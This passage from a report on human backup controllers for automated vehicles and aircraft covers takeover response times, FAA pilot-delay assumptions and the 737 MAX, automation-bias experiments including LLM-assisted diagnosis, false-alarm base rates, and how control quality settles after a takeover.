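The drivers in the top row had to hurry, so their response times of little more than a second don't prove that people need no longer than that. Several studies have found that short deadlines and heavy workloads produce fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering. Any driver who hadn't reacted within 3 seconds had crashed by then, so the data could not include longer response times.

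In the table, drivers given more warning used up only part of the extra time. Between 3 and 7 seconds of warning, each extra second went with about half a second of extra delay, leaving the other half as margin. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the fraction is approximate, but longer warnings do seem to leave drivers better off.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested non-urgent takeovers. Twenty-six drivers either monitored a simulated automated car or read a newspaper, and the car prompted them at intervals to take over on an ordinary stretch of motorway. Their responses were slower and more variable when they were reading. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers were travelling at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

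Responding slowly would have had no bad consequences, so drivers might have been able to respond in less than 25.7 seconds. The figure still shows what a designer should expect when a car initiates a planned handover, for instance before a motorway exit. University of Southampton researchers warned that a lead time of 7 seconds, taken from experiments on emergencies, could cause unnecessary swerving, abrupt lane changes or harsh braking in a planned handover.

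It also isn't the upper limit. A random group of 26 people has only about a 23% chance of including anyone from the slowest 1% of drivers. The drivers in the study got a request every 30 to 45 seconds, so they had little opportunity to drift off.

### Simulators and roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulated danger may not make people hurry, which would lengthen the measured times, but most other differences between an experiment and a working shift suggest that responses would be slower on the job. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors, Joost de Winter (a co-author of the pooled study) and others object that the sessions are too short for drivers to become bored or tired, or to develop the trust that comes from weeks of faultless automation.

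Vinayak Dixit and colleagues analysed the reports that companies filed on their early self-driving trials in California and found in 2016 that test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to regain control. The companies measured these times themselves, and the drivers were employed to watch the road and keep their hands ready. Disengagements were also fairly frequent at the time, so the drivers got practice. The figure shows how quickly an attentive, practised person can respond, but it is poor evidence of how quickly the same person would respond after the software had improved a hundredfold and disengagements had become rare.

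### The delays that aviation authorities assume

The certification rule for autopilots on large aircraft, in the Code of Federal Regulations (*14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*), forbids them to create hazardous deviations even when they malfunction. The rule assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time", but it doesn't give a number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives numbers in advisory circulars, which describe acceptable ways to comply with a rule but aren't binding.

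The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) splits a test of an autopilot failure into four stages: engineers insert the failure, the pilot recognises its effects, the pilot reacts, and the aircraft recovers. *Recognition* runs from the failure to the point when a pilot in service could be expected to see the need to act. *Reaction* runs from that point to the start of the recovery. The well-known delays of 3 seconds and 1 second cover only the reaction.

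| Phase of flight | Recognition, sudden failure | Reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | normally at least 1 s | 3 s | at least 4 s |
| Manoeuvring flight, approach | normally at least 1 s | 1 s | at least 2 s |
| Last phase of landing, below about 80 feet | normally at least 1 s | none | at least 1 s |

Sherry and Bashatah label the 3-second and 1-second values as recognition times, which makes the assumed total at least a second too short. They describe the total correctly for the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), where the test pilot allows 1 second for detection and 3 seconds for reaction.

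In these tests, a test pilot who spots the fault immediately must still wait until the delay has run out, then recover the aircraft without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force. In runtime assurance terms, the test checks whether the aircraft is still in a recoverable state four seconds after the failure. This is a good test of an aircraft, but it doesn't measure how fast the test pilot responds or check whether airline pilots will act within four seconds.

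The one-second minimum for recognition applies to a *hardover*, in which a control surface swings to its limit and the aircraft lurches. In a *slowover*, the surface moves gradually. The FAA acknowledges that in cruise, a slow sideways drift may go unrecognised "for a significant period of time" unless an alert draws attention to it. The total response time could then be minutes, of which reaction takes only 3 seconds. The manufacturer and the FAA have to agree on when recognition occurs, and their judgement can affect the total far more than the fixed 3-second reaction time.

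The 3-second value predates the 1968 circular that Sherry and Bashatah cite. It appears in the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), along with the 1-second value for low approaches and turning flight. The agency justified 3 seconds by saying that it had accepted that value in past certification programmes, and it cited no experiment. Those programmes had measured the delay from the moment when instruments such as an accelerometer registered the aircraft's response. Because pilots don't have those instruments, the agency decided to measure it from the moment when the pilot recognises the malfunction.

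The FAA also justified the delays by noting that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times. This justification depends on sustained attention, which people have trouble providing. For approaches, the agency told testers not to let the pilot know when a malfunction was coming, although the pilot might know the purpose of the flight. The agency therefore already recognised in 1965 that foreknowledge would distort the result.

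Other official delays vary greatly with the task. In a paper on helicopter engine failures, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) described a delay of 1 second in cruise and noted that designers typically used 0.3 seconds in other phases. The FAA's advice on avoiding mid-air collisions, which AOPA's *Training Tip* describes for private pilots, puts the time from seeing another aircraft to avoiding it at 12.5 seconds, including 5 seconds to become aware of the collision course. A pilot who sees a distant aircraft has to work out what it means, whereas the helicopter pilot feels a lurch and already knows the response.

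### Expected and unexpected failures

Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how much pilots' performance depends on knowing what is coming. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), they put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them three emergencies that every airline pilot practises: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each emergency occurred once as it does in pilots' regular checks and once in a way they didn't expect.

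The pilots responded promptly and similarly when the emergency was presented in the familiar way, but when it came unexpectedly, some were slow or chose the wrong response, and their responses varied far more. Casner and colleagues concluded that practising the same few events in the same way may produce memorised routines that carry over only modestly to other situations.

Eighteen pilots are too few to estimate the slowest 1% of responses, and the simulator session must have put them somewhat on guard. The result is still a problem for anyone certifying a human backup, because the same licensed pilots would have passed a test with announced failures but shown serious weaknesses in one with unannounced failures. Surprise also changed the spread of response times, so testers can't estimate responses to unexpected failures by adding a fixed second or two to the times measured for expected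 ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to adjust how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, and a single sensor could activate it. False readings from such a sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in total.

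The pilots were the backup if MCAS malfunctioned. The NTSB examined that role in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, pull back on the control column, trim away the extra force immediately, and use a memorised procedure if necessary. That procedure ends with two switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. A 2020 investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives gave the assumed response time as four seconds, which matches one second for recognition plus three for reaction.

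On these assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the incorrect assumptions about pilots' responses helped make reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. If Boeing had expected pilots to respond slowly or wrongly, it would have needed a more dependable trigger.

Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but with only part of the failure. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS in service. In the real aircraft, that reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and messages that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews faced several alarms, each with its own checklist, before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. The NTSB found that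 none of the crews responded to this combination by going straight to the procedure Boeing was counting on.

The malfunction was also hard to recognise as a runaway stabiliser. Pilots had learned to expect continuous movement, but MCAS stopped when they trimmed against it and started again five seconds after they let go. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times before he handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting off the stabiliser motor, and the crew did so and landed safely.

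The Lion Air captain responded to the first movements promptly and in the right direction, so a takeover-time experiment would have counted his response as a success. But he did not complete the recovery, which required him to work out why the nose kept dropping. A four-second allowance might have been more than enough for pulling back on the column, but it was much too short for diagnosing the problem amid several false alarms.

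Boeing had some warning from a 2012 simulator test. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. This implies that some airline pilots will take even longer to respond.

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots in light of all the alerts a failure could trigger, and to extend the review to other large aircraft. It also asked for validated methods for testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and for cockpit systems that help pilots find the cause when many alerts arrive together.

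### What has changed since

The first changes were to the aircraft. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the column. Congress later required further improvements, including another source for the measurement these sensors provide and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. The FAA (2025) plans to certify these improvements for the 737-10 and the other MAX models and to monitor the refitting of aircraft already in service.

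A 2020 law also bars the FAA from issuing a new or amended type certificate, which approves a design, unless the applicant has shown that the design accounts for "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions (section 119(b), as summarised in FAA, 2021). The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry body, made pilot response time one of twelve topics in its review of the 737 MAX recommendations (GAMA, 2023). GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* followed in December 2025 with a guide to choosing representative pilots for certification tests, so that manufacturers don't rely on their own test pilots alone.

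The numbers have hardly changed. The FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024), which covers flight control failures, defines the delay more clearly than older definitions did, as recognition plus reaction plus the time to operate any disconnect switch. But the usual minimum for recognition is still 1 second, and reaction is still 3 seconds in automatic flight above 1,000 feet and 1 second in manual flight, or 3 seconds in manual flight when control has to pass from one pilot to the other.

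Because MCAS operated in manual flight, the 2024 table alone would allow a pilot about 2 seconds plus the time to reach the switches, which is less than the four seconds that proved unrealistic. The law's requirement for realistic assumptions and an honest estimate of recognition time should both stop a manufacturer from relying on the table alone. But Sherry and Bashatah point out that applicants must formally justify a recognition time only when it is below 1 second. An applicant could therefore assume exactly 1 second for a confusing failure without formally justifying it.

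Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. In November 2026, the agency still listed *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (FAA, 2014), with its 3-second delay, as active. Research on alerts has also been slow. In October 2024, advisers to the FAA (2024) were still urging it to begin studying how alerting systems should direct a crew's attention, and they expected the work to take several years.

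### Choosing a figure

A designer should first decide what share of takeovers can be allowed to fail, then find the matching percentile in a distribution of response times. If one late takeover in a thousand is acceptable, the designer needs the 99.9th percentile. The pooled experiments put this at roughly 11 seconds for an urgent, prompted takeover in a car, and the 99th percentile at 7 to 8 seconds. If drivers may hold a phone, have traffic to consider and get no audible alert, even the 99th percentile is about 11 seconds. Designers can use these figures to reject a design early, but the figures are too optimistic to justify approving one, because they come mostly from short simulator sessions and leave out people who never responded.

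For approval, the distribution of response times has to come from people like the eventual operators, doing the planned job, who don't know that a failure is coming. Only each person's first encounter with a given failure should count, and anyone who never responds should be included as a failure to respond. The tests must include all the alarms that the failure would usually trigger, and response time must be measured until the system is safe. Nobody has such a distribution for the operator of the uncrewed cargo helicopter, and neither the car experiments nor the 3 seconds from airline certification can replace it. The helicopter may be a few seconds from a ridge, without the thousands of metres of air that an airliner in cruise usually has below it.

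A design should not rely on the mean response time, since roughly two people in five are slower, or on the response time of a test pilot who expects the failure. A slow response from a test pilot is strong evidence against a design, and Boeing should have treated it that way in 2012. But a fast one is little evidence of how quickly an airline crew would respond on a routine flight.

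## Biases in deciding whether to take over

Response time matters only once a person has decided to take over, and that decision can be wrong. The operator of the cargo helicopter might trust the neural network for too long while it drifts towards a ridge. They might obey a false terrain alert and climb into icing cloud. They might take over from a network that was flying an unusual but safe path around a gust. Or they might decide that wind alone is causing the drift, and then interpret every later sign the same way.

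Testers who check a human backup for bias need to look for all four errors, because reducing one can make another worse. For example, telling operators to trust the network less should lead to fewer late takeovers but more needless ones.

### Automation bias and complacency

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses *automation bias* in its narrower sense of over-trust, which means giving the system's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. *Complacency*, a related problem, means checking the automation too little. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described a mild case in 2016, when he wrote after trying the company's Autopilot that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails or calls.

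Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two types. In an *error of omission*, the person misses a problem because no automated aid pointed it out. In an *error of commission*, the person follows a wrong alert or recommendation without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. A human alternate can over-trust both the primary controller and the safety monitor. For example, an operator may stop looking at the terrain, assuming it is safe as long as the monitor hasn't sounded an alarm.

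Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do for a safety driver who also has to label events on a tablet. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

### An aid that was usually right

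Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centred in a simplified flight simulator while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

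Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 3%, so boredom or fatigue alone can't explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted them.

Still, the aid raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses to 89, because it helped on the 88 events it handled properly. But it made people much worse on the events it got wrong, which are the ones a human backup is there to handle. A tester who looked only at the overall score would approve the aid despite this.

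The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it was about 81% reliable in announcing events and 82% reliable in its instructions, when it was 94% reliable in both. Those who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both types. A questionnaire on how reliable operators think a system is could therefore miss the problem. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that the term "over-reliance" can hide the real causes of such errors and lead to ineffective remedies.

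Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights that gave them chances to make errors of both types. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. Someone who fills in missing evidence like this will find it hard to give up a first reading of the situation. Testers also can't rely on operators' accounts of why they took over, and need a recording of what the displays showed.

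### Knowledge of AI

Experience with AI changes how readily people accept its advice, but the relationship isn't linear. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from a partly or fully obscured picture. After answering, most received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.

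When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge tend towards automation bias, while complete beginners lean slightly away from it.

The switching rate is an imperfect measure of bias, though, because switching was correct whenever it replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Experienced people might have switched less because they recognised bad advice or because they distrusted all advice. There were also few real experts, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI makes operators safer, but it can't show how much training is needed.

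### Professionals given wrong advice

Doctors have been the main subjects of recent trials with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 of them assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions given to one group. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse, despite the training and the freedom to ignore them.

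*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 46 dermatology physicians on 736 decisions. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

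When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because the model had already persuaded them. The pattern is still a warning for cockpit design, where one faulty sensor may trigger several alerts, as on the 737 MAX.

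*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven of them read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

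Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. The doctors were therefore probably not copying the assessments wholesale. But the comparison included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to a convincing mistake.

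### From advice to control

Many of these studies follow what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge-advisor framework, in which a machine advises and a person makes the final decision. A human alternate controller instead supervises a primary that is already acting and will continue unless the person intervenes, so doing nothing amounts to accepting its decision. The evidence also changes from second to second, and the person may not have formed a view before the trouble starts.

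These differences probably make errors of omission more common in control tasks. Effort also affects whether people step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Taking over a vehicle always takes work, and it commits the person to driving.

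Experimenters also introduce far more errors than a good primary controller would make. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, which gave them reason to be suspicious. A driver whose car has driven correctly for months has much less reason to doubt it, so the experiments may understate how much people trust a reliable primary controller.

However, many participants in studies of automation bias had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. The four negative studies all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the positive studies also did this, and they found much weaker bias. Five of the positive studies used paid online workers, who earn more by hurrying. A safety driver has a strong reason to care, at least once the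 danger is clear.

The direction of the advice-taking results therefore applies to the standby job better than the percentages do. Skitka's experiment is closer to that job than the medical trials are, because her students had to control something and watch for events at the same time. But even they had to respond to about twelve events every eight minutes.

### False alarms and the base rate

A safety monitor can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault, and that the monitor detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, it would produce 99 correct alerts from the 100 real faults and 999 false alarms from the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or 9%, would be correct.

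In general, the share of alerts that are real is

*q* = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the proportion of checks with a fault, *s* is the monitor's sensitivity and *f* is its false-alarm rate. With *s* at 99%, the results are:

| Checks with a real fault | Real alerts if *f* = 1% | Real alerts if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

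Improving the primary controller moves the system to a lower row of the table. If engineers make faults ten times rarer and leave the monitor unchanged, the share of alerts that are real falls from 9% to 1%. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because nearly all the alerts are false alarms. To keep alerts as believable as before, engineers have to cut the false-alarm rate by about the same factor as the fault rate.

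Over the helicopter operator's four and a half hours of flying a night, the monitor whose alarms are real 9% of the time would give two or three false alarms, and a real one about every fourth night. In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about nine people in ten responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms had proved true. A person who did this and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones would answer 9% of the real ones, so the monitor and the person together would catch about 9% of faults, even though the monitor detects 99%.

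False alarms don't always make people lose trust in alerts. Christopher Wickens and colleagues reported in 2009 that nearly half of the collision alerts at five US air traffic control centres were false, but they found no sign that this made controllers ignore the real ones. Controllers can usually see on radar whether two aircraft are converging, while an operator who has only a warning light must judge from past experience whether to believe it.

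Whether someone should ignore an alert depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do as well as on the odds that the alert is real, just as a watcher's threshold for reporting a signal does. If 9% of alerts are real, acting is better whenever ignoring a real fault would do more than about ten times as much harm as a needless takeover. Ignoring a terrain warning could destroy the helicopter, while a needless climb in clear air wastes a few minutes, so the operator should climb every time, even though ten alerts in eleven are false. But an operator who lets a message about a slightly warm battery wait may be behaving sensibly, in which case the designers should not have made it an alarm.

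If there is time, the operator can also check a second, independent instrument before deciding. Suppose that instrument gives an abnormal reading ten times as often during a real fault as at other times. An abnormal reading then raises the chance that the alert is real from 9% to about 50%. Ignoring an alert is reasonable when good independent evidence rules out the fault, but a run of earlier false alarms is a poor reason to ignore one when the possible harm is large.

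A true alert can also get lost among others. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall despite a stall warning. Kahn and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the flurry of other alerts.

### Needless overrides

People also overrule automation that is working properly, even without a false alarm to prompt them. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, although the advice was right 75% of the time. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants were therefore right in at most about 64% of trials and would have done better by always following the advice.

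The experiment also compared several ways of presenting the advice. With one, participants overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. Their ability to tell wrong advice from right, measured as signal detection sensitivity, was poor in both cases, at about 0.3 and 0.4. The main difference was that participants were more reluctant to override any advice with the second display. A designer who saw only the drop in needless overrides might think this display had solved the problem, but it also led people to accept more wrong advice.

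Needlessly taking over a moving vehicle does more harm than needlessly rejecting advice, because a person who has only just begun to understand the situation replaces a working controller. Abrupt braking can cause a rear-end collision, and each unnecessary takeover uses up some of the operator's attention. Drivers probably override less readily than people who only have to click on a different answer, but a driver has good reason to override often if their employer punishes every missed hazard and never questions a takeover.

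An unnecessary takeover may do almost no harm if the backup controller is a rested pilot at a safe height. Testers therefore need to measure unnecessary takeovers as well as missed ones, and weigh both by their consequences in the planned use.

### Patriot and Aegis

Military air defence shows how an organisation can affect its operators' judgement. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both detect aircraft and missiles by radar, identify them and guide missiles towards them. Kahn and colleagues explain that both systems have one mode in which a person must order each engagement and another in which the system fires unless a person stops it.

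During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. In the other two, coalition aircraft were misclassified as threats, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator whose job was to prevent mistaken engagements made an error of commission by confirming one against a wrongly identified target.

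In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and blamed a series of human and machine failures. The Army's guidance made automatic operation the default because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. The Army also said Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

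The board estimated that there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that base rate, a system that mistook just one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would produce about four false targets for every real one. A habit of immediate confirmation might suit a mass missile attack, but it was very dangerous when friendly flights so outnumbered missiles.

The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify an Aegis target, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. Yet three years earlier, in July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had warnings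 of a possible attack, reported a descending military one.

The *Vincennes* crew discounted automation that was right, probably because they had already decided what they were looking at. Kahn and colleagues use the two cases to argue that organisations can bias operators towards trusting the machine or trusting themselves, and that neither policy removes the risk. The comparison can't show which policy is safer, because it covers a handful of accidents in different wars and doesn't count the engagements that went well. The manual used to illustrate the Navy's scepticism also appeared three years after the shootdown.

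A human alternate who confirms the machine's decisions adds little protection without independent information or the time and training to use it. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who called a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff "de facto a fully automated system".

### Which remedies work

*Training* has helped with some errors. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka explained errors of omission and commission to one group and told them how to avoid both. They followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But that is still 43%, and the training did not reduce errors of omission. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the screen or a second crew member. (The second person also had multiplication problems to solve.)

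People may learn more from seeing the automation fail. In a process-control simulation with 24 participants, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found in 2008 that exposure to rare failures during training made people check the automation more thoroughly, though not always enough. Training should therefore include missed faults, false alarms and cases in which the primary controller is right but looks wrong. Some exercises should not require a takeover, because operators who practise only justified takeovers learn to take over by default.

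Showing the machine's uncertainty looks promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. One group saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

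The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. People can also over-trust a traffic light, as they can any automated output, and a green light on a wrong recommendation might do the same harm as the supportive citations in the dermatology study. In runtime assurance, testers would have to check the uncertainty display in the situations where the primary fails, because a display that is accurate on average may wrongly show high confidence in those situations. An operator with three seconds left also has little time to interpret different levels of confidence.

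*Explanations* have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes even increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An explanation gives people the machine's reasons, but they need evidence from another source to catch its errors. For the helicopter operator, a separate camera view of the ridge would probably help more than an explanation of why the network chose its course.

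Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots *accountable* by telling them that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, so the correlation doesn't prove that a stronger sense of responsibility would improve anyone else's performance. A sense of accountability may be more useful for selecting operators than for managing them.

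Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to stay aware of this bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply. According to VdA, they apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

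The Act leaves most of the rules for cars and aircraft to separate safety legislation and exempts purely military systems, so Article 14 doesn't directly govern a safety driver or the crew of a military drone. Where it does apply, awareness of bias alone is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. In Skitka's study, students who had been warned about both types of error missed as many unannounced events as students who hadn't.

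## The quality of human control after a takeover

A person can correctly decide to take over, touch the controls in time and still lose control of the vehicle. Most takeover experiments stop timing at the first touch, but the recovery only begins there. The person still has to work out what the vehicle is doing on its own and where it is heading, make a first correction of roughly the right size, and settle into steady control.

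It can be hard to tell what the machine is doing because automation often switches off in parts. A car may stop steering but keep holding its speed. An aircraft may respond to the stick differently from a minute earlier because its computers changed their rules when the autopilot disconnected. *Mode confusion* means being wrong about which functions are active. In 2019, Valerie Gawron listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation. In about 38% of them, someone had selected the wrong mode or switched the system off by accident. The list includes only cases that ended badly, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen.

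### How long driving takes to settle

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured what drivers do in the first minute after automation switches off. Their results cover 37 people in a University of Leeds simulator, travelling on a simulated motorway in a car that steered and kept its speed by itself. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. The driver then drove for a minute before the automation came back on.

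For the first 10 seconds, drivers made few steering corrections, and the car moved little within its lane. Corrections and sideways movement rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds and levelled off only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the first 10 seconds as a lag before drivers really resumed control. Lane-keeping measured only over that period would therefore look excellent even though drivers were barely steering.

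When the automation switched off because the driver was looking away, drivers also needed 15 to 20 seconds to bring their eyes back to the centre of the road, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. After a scheduled switch-off, their gaze was steadier and they corrected their steering more. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect to. But by design, the unscheduled switch-offs came when drivers had just been inattentive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from that of looking away.

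The experiment also had no comparison group of people who had been driving manually all along, so although driving stopped changing after 35 to 40 seconds, it may or may not have been back to normal by then. The result also doesn't show that drivers need that long before they can avoid an obstacle. In other simulator experiments, drivers who had just resumed control responded to a potential collision more abruptly than people already driving, but drivers managed simple tasks without obvious difficulty when the automation had lasted only a minute.

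The time a designer needs to allow for a takeover therefore depends on what happens after it. A driver who brakes for one obstacle after 3 seconds may be poorly prepared to deal with a second one 10 seconds later.

### Why the person gets the hardest cases

A good monitor hands over when the primary controller is outside its competence, so the situations in which people take over are not a random sample of driving or flying. In this invented example, a vehicle meets two kinds of situation:

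| Situation | Share of all situations | Primary hands over | Person fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.1% of the time | 0.1% of the time |
| Difficult | 5% | 20% of the time | 10% of the time |

If the person drove all the time, they would fail in 0.6% of situations. But 91% of takeovers happen in difficult situations, so the person fails in about 9% of takeovers, fifteen times as often. If engineers improved the primary controller until it handled every ordinary situation, the person would fail in 10% of takeovers, even with the same skill.

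Some situations that are hard for a machine are easy for a person. A neural network may be unable to interpret a police officer's hand signals that any driver understands at a glance, and a human backup is very useful in such cases. The worst cases are those in which one cause disables both, such as the failure of a sensor that the autopilot and the pilot both depend on. Testers have to measure people's performance in the situations that trigger handovers, because neither people's average skill nor the difficulty for the machine predicts how well they will do.

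Sherry and Bashatah note that, under US rules, pilots should be able to handle an airliner without exceptional skill, strength or alertness, in emergencies as well as in normal flight. They also warn that response times can have especially long tails when the automation cannot interpret the situation and hands over control, citing Air France flight 447 as an example.

### Air France 447

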